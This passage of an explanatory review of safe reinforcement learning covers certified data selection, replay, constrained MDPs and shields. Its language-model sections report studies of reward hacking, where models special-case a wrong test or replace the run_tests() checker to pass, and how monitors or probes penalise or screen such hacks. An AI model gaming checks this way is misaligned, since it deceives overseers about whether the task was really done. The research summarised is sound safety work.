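On PointGoal2, none of the certified selections met the limit, so every certificate was wrong, yet the guarantee held. In general, the share of certificates that are wrong is at most δ divided by the probability of getting a certificate. For HalfCheetah, this bound is about 42%. A designer with one sample can estimate the probability of getting a certificate from the labels, but the estimate is too high where certificates are rare.

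The certificate also applies only to the training set and doesn't limit the policy's cost. On Swimmer, the cautious fallback selection was 14.5% unsafe, well below the 25% limit, but its clone had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20. Across the 15 tasks and five further ones, even clones trained only on safe trajectories exceeded the budget on three. Haroon and Fleming attribute this to imitation errors and to trajectories that were only just within budget.

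Luck is another possible cause. If a designer removes the 100 accidents from the Risky/Safe data, the remaining trajectories are all safe, but they include 900 Risky choices. A clone trained on them picks Risky 47% of the time and has an accident in 4.7% of its choices, only slightly less than the 5% without the filter. A Q-learner would do worse, because it would value Risky at +10.

A limit of 25% is also far too loose for rare disasters. Only 5% of the trajectories in the unfiltered Risky/Safe data are unsafe, so the whole dataset already satisfies it. A stricter limit needs many more labels. At α = 0.05, the selection must contain about 45 labelled trajectories, all of them safe, but the first test has only about 30, which is why Haroon and Fleming got no certificates at this level. At α = 0.001, a large selection would need about 2,300 labelled trajectories, again all safe.

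Haroon and Fleming ran the finished clones in the simulator to obtain a guarantee about the policy itself. Using 2,000 new episodes per training run, they certified that the average cost was within budget on ten of the 15 tasks. A separate test gave an upper limit of 22% on the probability that an episode exceeds its budget, averaged over tasks and training runs, compared with 63% for cloning all the data. Such tests provide the more useful guarantee, but outside a simulator they would require running a possibly unsafe policy thousands of times.

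### Retraining another learner on certified data

Because the certificate applies to the data, a designer can use the selection to train a different learner. Haroon and Fleming tried this with the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), a network that predicts actions from a requested reward and cost. Trained on all the data, CDT exceeded the budget on the eight tasks with goals or buttons. Requesting lower costs, down to a fifth of the budget, did not bring it within budget on any of these tasks.

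Of these eight tasks, only CarGoal1 and PointGoal1 had certified selections, and retraining CDT on those selections brought it within budget on both tasks. CDT was already safe on the other two tasks with certified selections.

| Task | Budget | Cost, all data | Cost, certified data | Reward, all data | Reward, certified data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 25 | 36.9 | 6.8 | 26.1 | 7.5 |
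| PointGoal1 | 25 | 36.8 | 5.4 | 20.2 | 5.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 20 | 5 | 1 | 2,756 | 2,048 |
| Walker2d | 20 | 1 | 3 | 2,712 | 2,686 |

Haroon and Fleming repeated the experiment with three selections per task and three training runs for each, and all 36 runs stayed within budget. Three of the 12 selections were more than 25% unsafe, so their certificates were wrong, but CDT remained safe on these too. This safety came with a drop in reward on the two navigation tasks, to about a quarter of what CDT had earned before.

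A looser limit of α = 0.40 produced certificates on eight of the nine tasks, but CDT met the budget on only 14 of 24 selections. On PointGoal1, the selection used in the main comparison gave a cost of 41.5, higher than the cost from training on all the data. Clones of the same 24 selections met the budget on 22, probably because a clone averages over all the trajectories, so the safe majority outweighs the rest. CDT instead targets the highest rewards, which often come from the remaining unsafe trajectories. The number of unsafe trajectories a dataset can safely contain therefore depends on the learner trained on it.

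On CarRun, one of the five further tasks, a policy cloned from all the data was safe, but CDT exceeded the budget. Even when trained on a certified selection with only 5% unsafe trajectories, CDT exceeded the budget in one of three runs. Haroon and Fleming conclude that these violations came from how CDT learns, which filtering the data can't correct.

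## Selecting training samples for language models

Language models write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question, a checking program or a second model scores them, and the update makes the better answers more likely. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common method, compares the answers to one question with each other. The advantage of an answer with reward rᵢ is

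Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The learner normally uses a group of answers for a few updates and then discards it, but it can store answers and add them to later groups.

Biased sampling affects language-model training differently from tabular Q-learning. Adding a token to a text always produces the same longer text, and a reliable checker always gives the same answer the same score, so biased sampling has no random outcomes to reweight. But GRPO directly changes the probabilities of answers, so replaying some answers more often can change the policy, as it does for a behaviour clone.

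### Replaying correct answers

In *RLEP*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) replayed only correct answers. They first trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model for mathematics, for 400 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning. They then had the trained model write 64 answers to each question and stored those verified as correct, requiring at least two per question. With these answers stored, they restarted training from the original model. At each step, the model wrote 16 new answers to a question, and the algorithm added two randomly drawn stored answers and computed the advantages over all 18.

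Suppose a correct answer has a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. If all 16 new answers are wrong, ordinary GRPO learns nothing from the question, because no answer is better than the average. Adding two correct replayed answers to the group gives them an advantage of about 2.8 each and the wrong answers about −0.35, so the model learns from questions it cannot yet answer. The update's importance weight, as written, does not account for the replayed answers having come from a different policy, so it does not cancel the oversampling of correct answers.

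On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, RLEP reached the ordinary run's best score of 38.2% in 135 steps, while the ordinary run took 380. RLEP's own best score was 39.9%. It also scored higher than the ordinary run on AIME 2025 (22.3% against 19.8%) and AMC 2023 (82.2% against 77.0%). The step counts exclude the first run, which produced the stored answers.

Zhang and colleagues also replayed wrong answers with the correct ones, but this did not measurably improve results. They suggest this is because mistakes vary too much between models and stages of training. In the Risky/Safe example, the learner can at any time repeat the action that led to a recorded accident. A language model, however, may never write the same long wrong answer again, so making that sequence of tokens less likely prevents few future mistakes.

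### Replaying safe answers during fine-tuning

Replay can also preserve existing behaviour. Fine-tuning a chat model on a harmless task can make it comply with harmful requests more often, much as value networks forget accidents. When Fang, Zhou and Chen fine-tuned Llama 3 on school mathematics, its rate of harmful responses on one safety test rose from 10.5% to 22.9%. Mixing in the model's original safety training data can reduce this effect, but developers rarely publish that data.

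*GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) therefore has the model generate a substitute. Before fine-tuning, the model writes safety-related requests and answers them. The pipeline filters the requests for quality and relevance, removes duplicates, uses a second model to find unsafe answers, and replaces those with safe ones. These safety examples make up 10% of the fine-tuning data, and the rest comes from the new task. The method uses supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate given answers, so it does not concern replay in reinforcement learning.

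If there are enough "difficult" cases, in which the model's first answer was unsafe, they make up half of the safety examples. They are usually less than 10% of the generated data, so the sampling rule overrepresents them at least fivefold.

The table gives averages over five fine-tuning tasks. The models were given requests from four safety datasets, and the harmful response rate is the share of their responses that a separate model classified as unsafe.

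| Model | Harmful responses, no replay | Harmful responses, with replay | Task accuracy, no replay | Task accuracy, with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.95% | 0.50% | 59.7% | 59.5% |
| Llama 3 | 6.28% | 0.58% | 64.8% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 16.41% | 10.70% | 71.7% | 71.5% |
| Mistral | 45.54% | 13.68% | 60.6% | 57.4% |

Task accuracy hardly changed for three of the models, but Mistral's fell from 82% to 73% on a test of resolving pronouns and from 57% to 53% on medical questions. Fang and colleagues measured harmful responses but not refusals, so these figures don't show whether the models also began to refuse harmless requests.

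For Llama 3, most of the improvement came from the corrected answers. Replaying the model's answers without filtering or correction reduced the harmful response rate only from 6.28% to 5.91%. Filtering the requests and removing the unsafe answers brought it to 4.99%, and replacing those answers with safe ones brought it to 0.58%. Unlike removing an unsafe answer, correcting it gives the model an example of how to respond to that kind of request. On OLMo 2, which was already safer, replay without filtering or correction reduced the rate from 0.95% to 0.55%.

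The source and amount of safety data also mattered. When Fang and colleagues used BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, instead of the generated examples, Llama 3's harmful response rate rose to 31.6%. Raising the share of generated examples from 10% to 30% increased the rate on one test from 0.86% to 8.07%. Fang and colleagues suspect the additional data introduced noise. Another possible cause is that there were too few difficult cases to make up half of the larger sample.

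### Training on answers without hacks

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, 2025) tested whether removing every example of reward hacking from the training data prevents a model from learning to reward hack. Reward hacking means passing the checks without properly solving the task. The study used coding problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass every test only by treating the wrong test's input as a special case, which counted as a hack.

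They instructed GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution, and 28% of its answers were hacks. They sampled ten answers per problem, used a language model to judge which ones had no hack, and removed any remaining hacks. Manual checks found two or three hacks that the judge had missed. The final dataset contained 146 answers. They then deleted the instruction from the prompts and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the answers. Like GR-SAP, this was supervised fine-tuning, with no replay buffer or reinforcement learning.

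On new problems of the same kind, the fine-tuned model hacked significantly more often than the original. In a control run that left the instruction in the training prompts, the hack rate fell. Azarbal and colleagues attribute the increase to the reasoning the model wrote before each program. Half of these reasoning texts mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% identified a test as wrong. The programs contained no hacks, but the training also taught the model to write this kind of reasoning without being told to pass the tests.

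Training a model on honest answers can increase hacking. Suppose that, without the instruction, 10% of the model's answers contain reasoning about passing the tests, and half of those end in a hack, so the hack rate is 5%. With the instruction, 60% contain such reasoning, and half of those again end in a hack. If the designer removes the hacks from 100 of these answers, 30 of the remaining 70, or 43%, still contain the reasoning. Suppose that training on them teaches the model to reason this way 43% of the time, but only lowers the chance that such reasoning ends in a hack from 50% to 25%. The hack rate then rises from 5% to about 11%.

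If another model already reasoned this way 60% of the time and hacked in half of those cases, the same training would lower its hack rate from 30% to 11%. This fits the results for other models. Training on GPT-4o-mini's filtered answers without the instruction increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often before training. In every model, training without the instruction led to more hacking than training with it left in.

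A model can therefore still learn a bad behaviour from the remaining samples after every sample labelled bad is removed. Similarly, the clone still picks Risky after training on accident-free data.

Several commenters on the post question how far the result extends. One says that filtering might leave mostly problems where hacking is unnatural, so that the answers mention hacking but don't contain it. Azarbal responds that sampling ten answers often produced an honest one even for problems with high hack rates. Another commenter asks whether longer training would eventually reduce hacking. In the calculation above, it would if the model learned that this reasoning never ends in a hack. Others suggest training on the programs without the reasoning to test the explanation more directly, and Azarbal agrees that this would be valuable. She and her colleagues confirmed the effect only in this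 coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. They think the effect is almost certainly not why frontier models hack today.

Changing the training prompts can also reduce how much unwanted behaviour a model learns. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) added a request for the unwanted behaviour to the prompts used in supervised fine-tuning, for example by asking for code that works only on the provided tests. In four settings, the models learned less of the unwanted behaviour, with no substantial loss of the desired abilities. What a model learns from an answer therefore depends on the prompt, and a filter that examines only the answers does not account for this.

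### Preferences that survive a filter

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pass on a preference through data that contain no mention of it. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) largely followed their method in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a teacher model to love a certain animal, then asked it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything other than such numbers and separators. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train a student model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about the animal, and asked the student for its favourite animal.

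In one setting, the share of answers naming the wolf rose from about 9% to 50%. But the effect is fragile and depends on LoRA, a method that keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small number of added ones. A setting called the rank determines how many are added. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the one for eagles at rank 64, while the one for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. When Nief and colleagues updated all of the model's parameters, the effect disappeared.

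The effect also depends on the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before a conversation. The 50% figure is for a student trained and tested with the same system prompt. When Nief and colleagues tested it without one, the share was only 13%. A designer who tests the student under a different system prompt could therefore miss a preference that appears in use. Nief and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Schrodi and colleagues, in which a more specific filter eliminated the effect. The filter excluded from the training updates the tokens on which the teacher's and student's predictions differed.

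Azarbal and colleagues considered whether subliminal learning explained their result. They expected that a purely subliminal effect would not carry over to a different base model, the model from which fine-tuning starts. Training on their data increased hacking relative to the control in every base model, so they concluded that the effect was not purely subliminal. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, which had written the data, so subliminal learning may have contributed there.

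### Screening answers during reinforcement learning

*Steering RL Training* describes a similar test in reinforcement learning, using newly written answers rather than replayed ones. The test used GRPO to train a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to solve programming problems. The prompt named the function that would check the solution, run_tests(), and a flaw in the environment let the model replace it with its own. An answer counted as a hack if it passed only the model's version of the tests. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. After 200 training steps with no countermeasure, it hacked in about 79%.

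Filtering worked well, with a final hack rate of 0.9% when a perfect monitor screened out every hack before the update. When the monitor instead subtracted a penalty from the reward of each hack, the rate was about 0%. Both models solved more problems than one trained without the flaw. Screening still allowed a few hacks because correct solutions that also replaced the test function did not count as hacks, so they stayed in the training data and became more common.

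Screening out hacks can encourage a model to replace the test function. Suppose a group of 16 answers has four that are correct without replacing the function, four that are correct but replace it, four hacks, and four that are wrong without replacing it. Correct answers and hacks have a reward of 1, and wrong answers have 0. After screening removes the hacks, each correct answer has an advantage of about 0.71 and each wrong answer has about −1.41. The advantages of the remaining answers that replace the function add up to about +2.8, and those of the others to about −2.8, so the update favours replacing the function.

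With a penalty of 1, hacks get the same reward as wrong answers. Correct answers then have an advantage of +1 and all others −1. The advantages sum to zero both for answers that replace the function and for those that don't, so the update does not favour replacing it. Screening is biased because it removes failed answers that replace the function but keeps failed answers that don't. Deleting interrupted episodes distorts the estimated value of an action in the same way.

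Realistic monitors make mistakes. With monitors deliberately made 90% or 70% accurate, penalties still reduced hacking more than screening did, but they also reduced coding ability more. A monitor's overall accuracy did not determine how well it worked. With penalties from the 90% accurate monitor, the model learned to hack in one of three training runs, and the average hack rate was 15%. Penalties based on a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, kept the hack rate at 0% in all three runs, although the probe was only about 80% accurate during training. This may be because the probe also detected early signs of hacking. When the same type of probe was used to screen out answers instead, the model learned to hack in one of the three runs.

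## The same choice under biased replay, reward changes, constraints and action blocking

In the coding experiment, subtracting a penalty for each hack reduced hacking more than removing the hacks from the training samples. In tabular Q-learning, the two approaches are more closely related, because every biased sampling rule that converges gives the same result as some change to the reward.

### Biased replay as a reward change

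Suppose the sampling rule and the replay shares have settled, so the learner sees each pair's outcomes with the fixed probabilities of the effective environment. Let Q̃ be the table it converges to. Write Ẽ for the mean over the outcomes the learner sees and E for the mean over the true outcomes. The bias then shifts a pair's mean target by

D(s, a) = Ẽ[ r + γ max Q̃(s′, ·) ] − E[ r + γ max Q̃(s′, ·) ]

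Because Q̃ is a fixed point, every entry equals the mean of its targets as the learner sees them:

Q̃(s, a) = Ẽ[ r + γ max Q̃(s′, ·) ] = E[ r + D(s, a) + γ max Q̃(s′, ·) ]

The right-hand side contains only true probabilities. This is the fixed-point equation of ordinary Q-learning in the real environment, with r + D(s, a) in place of the reward r. It has exactly one solution, so the limiting Q-values are optimal for the true transitions and the changed reward.

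In the Risky/Safe example, making each accident twice as likely to be drawn as an ordinary outcome lowers Risky's Q-value from +4 to about −0.9, so D is about −4.9. The designer would get the same Q-values by subtracting about 4.9 points from the reward every time the learner takes Risky, or by subtracting about 49 points only when an accident happens.

Szlak and Shamir describe their method as learning a safe policy without changing the optimisation criterion. The code does leave the criterion unchanged, but the learner ends up with the best policy for r + D, an objective no one specified explicitly. The same average update can be described as biased replay with reward r or as a change of reward to r + D, just as an average update in prioritised replay can be described as a change in the sampling rule or in the loss function.

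The designer can't usually calculate D in advance, because it depends on the Q-values at the end of training. D also changes automatically when the environment changes. Suppose an action gives a reward of 0 but leads, one time in ten, to a state with a guaranteed loss of 50. At γ = 0.9, its mean target is −4.5. If half of the training samples lead to the bad state, the mean target is −22.5 and D is −18. If the designer then reduces the loss to 10, D shrinks to −3.6 once new records have replaced the old ones. A penalty of 18 written into the reward would stay at 18 until someone changed it.

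### Reward changes that no sampling rule can reproduce

Biased replay cannot reproduce every reward penalty, because a penalty can be any size and the effect of replay is bounded. A pair's Q-value under biased replay is a weighted average of its recorded targets, so it must lie between the lowest and highest of them. Risky's targets are +10 and −50 and its true mean is +4, so D, the shift from that mean, must lie between −54 and +6.

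Safe has only one outcome, so D is zero for Safe under every sampling rule. If the designer learned that Safe was bad, no amount of replay could discourage the agent from choosing it.

Replay also can't discourage a harm that the reward omits. Suppose a delivery robot earns +10 for each parcel, whether or not it breaks something on the way, and the breakage doesn't affect its later rewards. Every target is then +10, so the Q-value would be +10 even if the robot broke something in every training sample. The designer has to put the harm into the reward or count it separately.

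The learner also cannot replay an accident that has not happened. If an action causes an accident once in 1,000 tries on average, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 tries is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The learner needs about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of recording at least one. A penalty for each accident has the same weakness, because it has no effect until the first accident happens. Only a penalty on the action itself works from the start, and the designer must already know that the action is dangerous to set one.

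### Reward changes that leave the policy alone

Designers often add rewards to speed up learning, for example by rewarding progress towards a goal. This practice is known as reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, identified a form of shaping that never changes which policies are optimal. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to each transition from s to s′ the reward

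F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode, the potential added on entering each state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it. If the final state has a potential of zero, the discounted sum of the added rewards is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

Suppose an accident leads to a separate crash state before the episode ends. To discourage accidents, the designer gives that state a potential of −20 and all others zero. At γ = 0.9, the learner loses 18 points on entering the crash state. One step later it gains 20 points for leaving, which are worth 18 at the time of the crash. The penalty therefore cancels out, and Risky remains the better choice.

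Ng and colleagues also proved that potential-based shaping is the only added reward with this property in general, apart from rescaling all rewards by a positive factor. Any other addition makes a suboptimal policy look best in some environment. They attribute several known "bugs" in shaping to such additions. In one case from 1998, a simulated cyclist earned rewards for progress towards its goal and learned to ride in a loop, collecting the reward repeatedly. With potential-based shaping, it would have lost the reward for approaching the goal when it moved away again.

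To steer the policy, a reward change must therefore take another form, but even then it may leave the policy unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies in a given task. In the Risky/Safe example, this larger set includes every penalty below 20 points per accident. With a 19-point penalty, Risky is still worth 2.1 and the learner still takes it every time.

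### Constraints and the price of an accident

A constrained Markov decision process counts harm separately from reward. Each step has a cost c as well as a reward r, and the designer sets a budget b. The problem is to

maximise the expected total reward, subject to: expected total cost ≤ b

In the Risky/Safe example, count each accident as 1 and everything else as 0. A policy that takes Risky with probability x has an accident rate of 0.1x and an average reward of 2 + 2x. Under the earlier cap of 0.05 accidents per choice, the best policy has x = 0.5 and an average reward of 3.

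The usual way to solve such a problem is to attach a price λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, to the cost:

reward − λ (cost − budget) = 2 + 2x − λ (0.1x − 0.05)

For a fixed λ, maximising this expression is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc, so the multiplier λ acts as a penalty for each accident. Taking Risky more often raises the expression if λ is below 20 and lowers it if λ is above 20. The right value of λ is 20, at which Risky and Safe both average +2 after the penalty. This is also the rate at which loosening the cap improves the reward. Raising the cap from 5% to 6% raises the best average reward from 3 to 3.2, a gain of 0.2 points for 0.01 more accidents.

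But a fixed penalty of 20 would not produce the constrained policy, because it makes Risky and Safe equally good for the learner, which might then take Risky always, never or some of the time. At 19.9 it always takes Risky and has twice the permitted accidents, while at 20.1 it always takes Safe. Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, warn that a fixed multiplier can lead to poor compliance for this kind of reason, and adjust it during training instead.

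Eitan Altman set out the theory of these problems in a 1999 book, and recent work such as *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) still draws on it. If the designer knows the transition probabilities, the problem is a linear program whose unknowns are the discounted shares of time the policy spends on each state-action pair. Total reward and total cost are linear in these shares, and so are the equations that link the time spent in one state to the time spent in the next. With a single budget, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state. In the example, that is the state where the learner chooses between Risky and Safe.

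### When the accident probability changes

The methods differ most clearly when an environment is more or less dangerous than the designer expected. In the table, Risky's accident probability changes, and each learner retrains from scratch with its settings unchanged. Each cell gives the final policy's accident rate and average reward. Variance-weighted replay uses β = 5, a replay share of at least one half, and a buffer that still contains at least one accident.

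| Accident probability | Ordinary Q-learning | Accidents drawn twice as often | Variance-weighted replay | Penalty of 20 per accident | Cap of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4%, +7.6 | 4%, +7.6 | 0%, +2 | 4%, +7.6 | 4%, +7.6 |
| 8% | 8%, +5.2 | 0%, +2 | 0%, +2 | 8%, +5.2 | 5%, +4.0 |
| 12% | 12%, +2.8 | 0%, +2 | 0%, +2 | 0%, +2 | 5%, +2.3 |

Doubling the weight of accidents makes the learner switch to Safe at an accident probability of about 7%, and the penalty of 20 makes it switch at 10%. Below its threshold, neither method reduces accidents. With the penalty, a safer environment can lead to more accidents, because the learner chooses Safe at 12% and has none, but takes Risky every time at 8% and exceeds the cap. Sampling weights derived from CVaR would also have a switching point, but the designer would know which measure of risk the weights optimise.

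Only the constrained learner stays within 5% in every row while using the whole allowance when it helps. To do so, it has to adjust its multiplier, the extra penalty it applies to each accident. With an accident probability of p, the right multiplier is (8 − 60p)/p as long as the cap restricts the policy, which gives 40 at 8% and about 6.7 at 12%. The penalty must be higher when accidents are rarer because Risky is then more attractive.

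This advantage depends on retraining. If the designer trains the constrained policy with a 10% accident probability, and that probability doubles after training stops, the policy still takes Risky half the time. Its accident rate rises to 10%, twice the cap. A learner that always chooses Safe because of biased replay has no accidents in either environment.

### Violations during training

The learner normally has to find λ by trial and error. It raises the price when costs exceed the budget and lowers it when they don't:

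λ ← max( 0, λ + η (measured cost − budget) )

Suppose η is 20 and λ starts at zero. While the learner always takes Risky, its accident rate is 0.05 above the cap, so λ rises by 1 with each update. After 20 updates λ reaches 20, and from then on the learner alternates between always taking Risky and always taking Safe. Its accident rate then averages exactly 5%, but half of its policies have a rate of 10%. If training stops on one of those, the designer gets a policy with twice the permitted rate.

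Such oscillation is a known weakness of these methods. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares the update above to integral control, in which a controller responds to the accumulated error, and describes variants that also respond to the current error and its rate of change. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the oscillation to the multiplier's delayed response, which makes the penalty too small at first and too large later. It adds a quadratic penalty that takes effect as soon as a violation occurs. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them, which reduced oscillation, but only in simulated tests.

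The seriousness of the oscillation depends on how one counts violations. If safe episodes offset unsafe ones, the alternating learner has no violation in the long run. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, use a stricter count that adds up only the amounts by which each episode's policy exceeds its limit. Under this count, the alternating learner accumulates a violation of 500 × 0.05, or 25, over 1,000 further episodes, and the total keeps growing. This count suits tasks such as automated anaesthesia, where a safe operation does not undo the harm of an earlier unsafe one.

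Their algorithm tightens the budget by a safety margin, which is large at first and shrinks as the learner gathers data. It also adds a bonus for randomness in the policy and a penalty on large multipliers. In the Risky/Safe example, the bonus would make the learner shift gradually from Risky to Safe as λ passes 20, so it could settle on a mixture instead of jumping back and forth.

Zuo and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the total strict violation over T episodes stays nearly constant as T grows. They also prove that the policy eventually has no violation. In exchange, the method learns slowly. The margin shrinks roughly as T^(−1/6), so it takes a million episodes to fall to a tenth of its initial size. The bound on the average loss of reward falls at the same rate.

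"Nearly constant" can still mean a large number, because the proof allows the greatest possible violation in every episode of an initial phase. The formula for the length of this phase contains the ninth power of the number of steps per episode, which is about two million for five steps. In tests on small random environments with 20 states, the algorithm kept violations near zero while two others oscillated. However, the researchers had multiplied the safety margin by 0.00001 to make learning less cautious and faster, so the tests show that the approach can work but don't confirm the guarantee for the margin in the theorem.

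### Guarantees for the finished policy

Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, ask how many episodes a learner needs before it can return a good policy. They distinguish two standards. Under relaxed feasibility, the policy's reward may fall short of the optimum by ε, and its cost may exceed the budget by ε. Under strict feasibility, the reward may still fall short by ε, but the expected cost must be within the budget. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, the number of episodes grows as

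relaxed: SAH³ / ε²  strict: SAH⁵ / (ε²ζ²)

apart from constants and logarithms. The quantity ζ, the Slater constant, is the gap between the budget and the cost of the safest policy. In the Risky/Safe example, Safe has no accidents, so ζ is 0.05. With one step per episode, the strict standard then takes about 1/0.05², or 400, times as many episodes as the relaxed one.

The formula has no finite value when ζ is zero, as it would be if the designer allowed no accidents. Strict feasibility therefore requires a budget that leaves some room. Zuo and colleagues also need this gap. A designer who wants to rule out accidents entirely needs another kind of method.

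Both guarantees hold with high probability for the returned policy, but the learner may exceed the budget during training. The returned policy is a random mixture of all the policies from training. Its average cost is within the budget, but individual policies in the mixture may exceed it, as the Risky half of the alternating learner does.

These proofs cover tabular environments. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) extends such results to environments where the learner must first discover a compact description of the states. Its learner collects data partly through random actions, so it too must risk violations to learn. For neural networks in general, the guarantees are weaker. Constrained policy optimisation, which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, limits each update to a small change that should keep the estimated cost within the budget.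 *Deep Reinforcement Learning* says this method nearly satisfies the constraint and contrasts it with simpler methods that only adjust a multiplier. In practice, constrained learners can far exceed their budgets, as the Constrained Decision Transformer did before Haroon and Fleming retrained it on safer data.

Learning from a fixed dataset avoids new accidents during training, but the guarantee then depends on what the data contain. Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) write in *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* that earlier guarantees for this setting required the data to cover every policy the learner might consider. That would mean recording practically every dangerous action, which they call clearly impractical. They trace the requirement in one earlier method to the multiplier, because adjusting it correctly takes accurate cost estimates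 for every policy the learner reaches during training.

Wei and colleagues replace the multiplier with a fixed penalty on positive estimated cost. They need the data to cover only the reference policy, the one the learned policy is compared with. Suppose Risky makes up 5% of the data and the reference policy takes it half the time, so that Risky is ten times as common under the policy as in the data. Their measure of coverage, the root mean square of such ratios over the data, is then about 2.3. It would be infinite if the data contained no Risky choices.

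Their algorithm then produces a policy that earns at least as much reward as the reference policy at the same level of safety, up to an error that shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of recorded transitions. This guarantee is useful if the reference is a careful human driver, but it is not enough if the reference policy has too many accidents.

### Harms that are hard to price

Constrained methods also need someone to define the cost function. Low and Kumar argue that this is no easier than designing a reward, because people can often recognise unsafe behaviour but can't assign it a number. Some harms depend on history. For example, whether a second dose of a drug is dangerous depends on when the patient had the first, and a state that records only the patient's present condition may not include the time of that dose.

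They therefore train a network on stretches of behaviour labelled safe or unsafe. It processes the steps in order, keeps a summary of what has happened so far, and estimates the probability that each step is safe. The product of these probabilities is the estimate for the whole stretch. Ten steps at 0.99 give about 0.90, and changing one of them to 0.1 lowers the product to about 0.09. The constraint then requires the average of the whole-stretch estimates to stay above a chosen level.

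Low and Kumar also give the summary to the policy so that it can react to what has already happened. A policy without the summary could not fully comply with the constraint. Biased replay in its usual form has the same limitation because it keeps only one value per state and action.

### Blocking actions

A shield checks each action before the learner carries it out and replaces any that are too dangerous. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues proposed a shield for reinforcement learning in 2018, with the safety requirement written as a logical rule.

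The simplest kind of shield needs a list of error states and a model of which next states are possible after each action, but not their probabilities. The designer starts with all states that are not errors and removes every state in which no action is certain to keep the learner in the set. This may leave other states without a safe action, so the designer repeats the step until there are no more states to remove. The shield then allows only actions that are certain to keep the learner in the remaining set. If the learner starts in that set and the model omits no possible outcome, the learner can never reach an error state, no matter what it has learned.

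In the Risky/Safe example, the shield blocks Risky from the first step, so there are no accidents during training. Neither biased replay nor a multiplier can guarantee this. The average reward is +2, the same as for a learner that biased replay has led to choose Safe.

Sometimes no action is certain to be safe. In the cliff world that Szlak and Shamir used, the starting cell is next to the cliff, and every move from it can slip in a random direction. The shield would have removed the starting cell from the safe set, so its guarantee would be void from the first move. The designer could instead allow a small risk at each step, but with a limit of 4% per step, a learner that uses the full allowance at each of 20 steps has a 56% chance of at least one accident.

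A designer without a reliable model can train a network to predict danger. The filter that Ju and colleagues built for their four-legged robot works this way. Its critic predicts how safe the robot will be after the proposed action. If the prediction falls short of the required level by an amount g, the filter changes the action to

proposed action + [ g / (‖a‖² + σ²/k) ] · a

where a is the direction in which predicted safety rises fastest, with a length ‖a‖ equal to the rate of the rise. The disagreement among the critic's networks is σ, and k sets how strongly the filter resists leaving part of the shortfall uncorrected. Suppose ‖a‖ is 1 and g is 0.6. If the networks agree, the filter moves the action by 0.6 and removes the whole shortfall. If they disagree so much that σ²/k is 1, it moves the action by only 0.3 and leaves half of the shortfall.

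The filter therefore responds less strongly to a given shortfall when the critic is uncertain, as it tends to be in unfamiliar conditions. This avoids large corrections based on poor predictions, but a robot is also likely to need help in those conditions. The cautious averaging of the critic's predictions partly offsets this, because disagreement among them also lowers the safety estimate and so increases g.

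Ju and colleagues considered two ways of predicting the effect of an action. The first uses the simulator's model of the robot's movements. They warn that a mismatch between this model and the real robot could make the filter push actions in the wrong direction. The second way trains the critic directly on recorded states and actions, which avoids the model but makes the filter depend on the data. Neither version comes with a proof that the robot won't fall. The critic learned from oversampled failures, so the filter itself relies on biased replay.

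By itself, a shield also doesn't change the learner's preferences. If the learner has tried Risky without a shield and values it at +4, it will choose Risky again once the shield is off. Ju and colleagues reduce this problem by also training the policy to choose actions close to those the shield outputs.

### The case for biased replay

Biased replay takes less design work than any of these methods. The designer doesn't have to define a cost function, choose a budget or build a model, and the update rule and reward stay the same. In a system that already has a replay buffer, the designer only has to change how the program samples from it, which may take a few lines of code. Szlak and Shamir stress that the method is simple and needs no outside knowledge or expert advice.

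Biased replay can also be more selective than a change to the update rule. Szlak and Shamir point out that treating good and bad surprises differently, as Mihatsch and Neuneier did, affects every state-action pair, while a sampling rule can target only a few. The recorded reward automatically accounts for the severity of an accident. In a neural network, frequent replay of stored accidents can also prevent forgetting.

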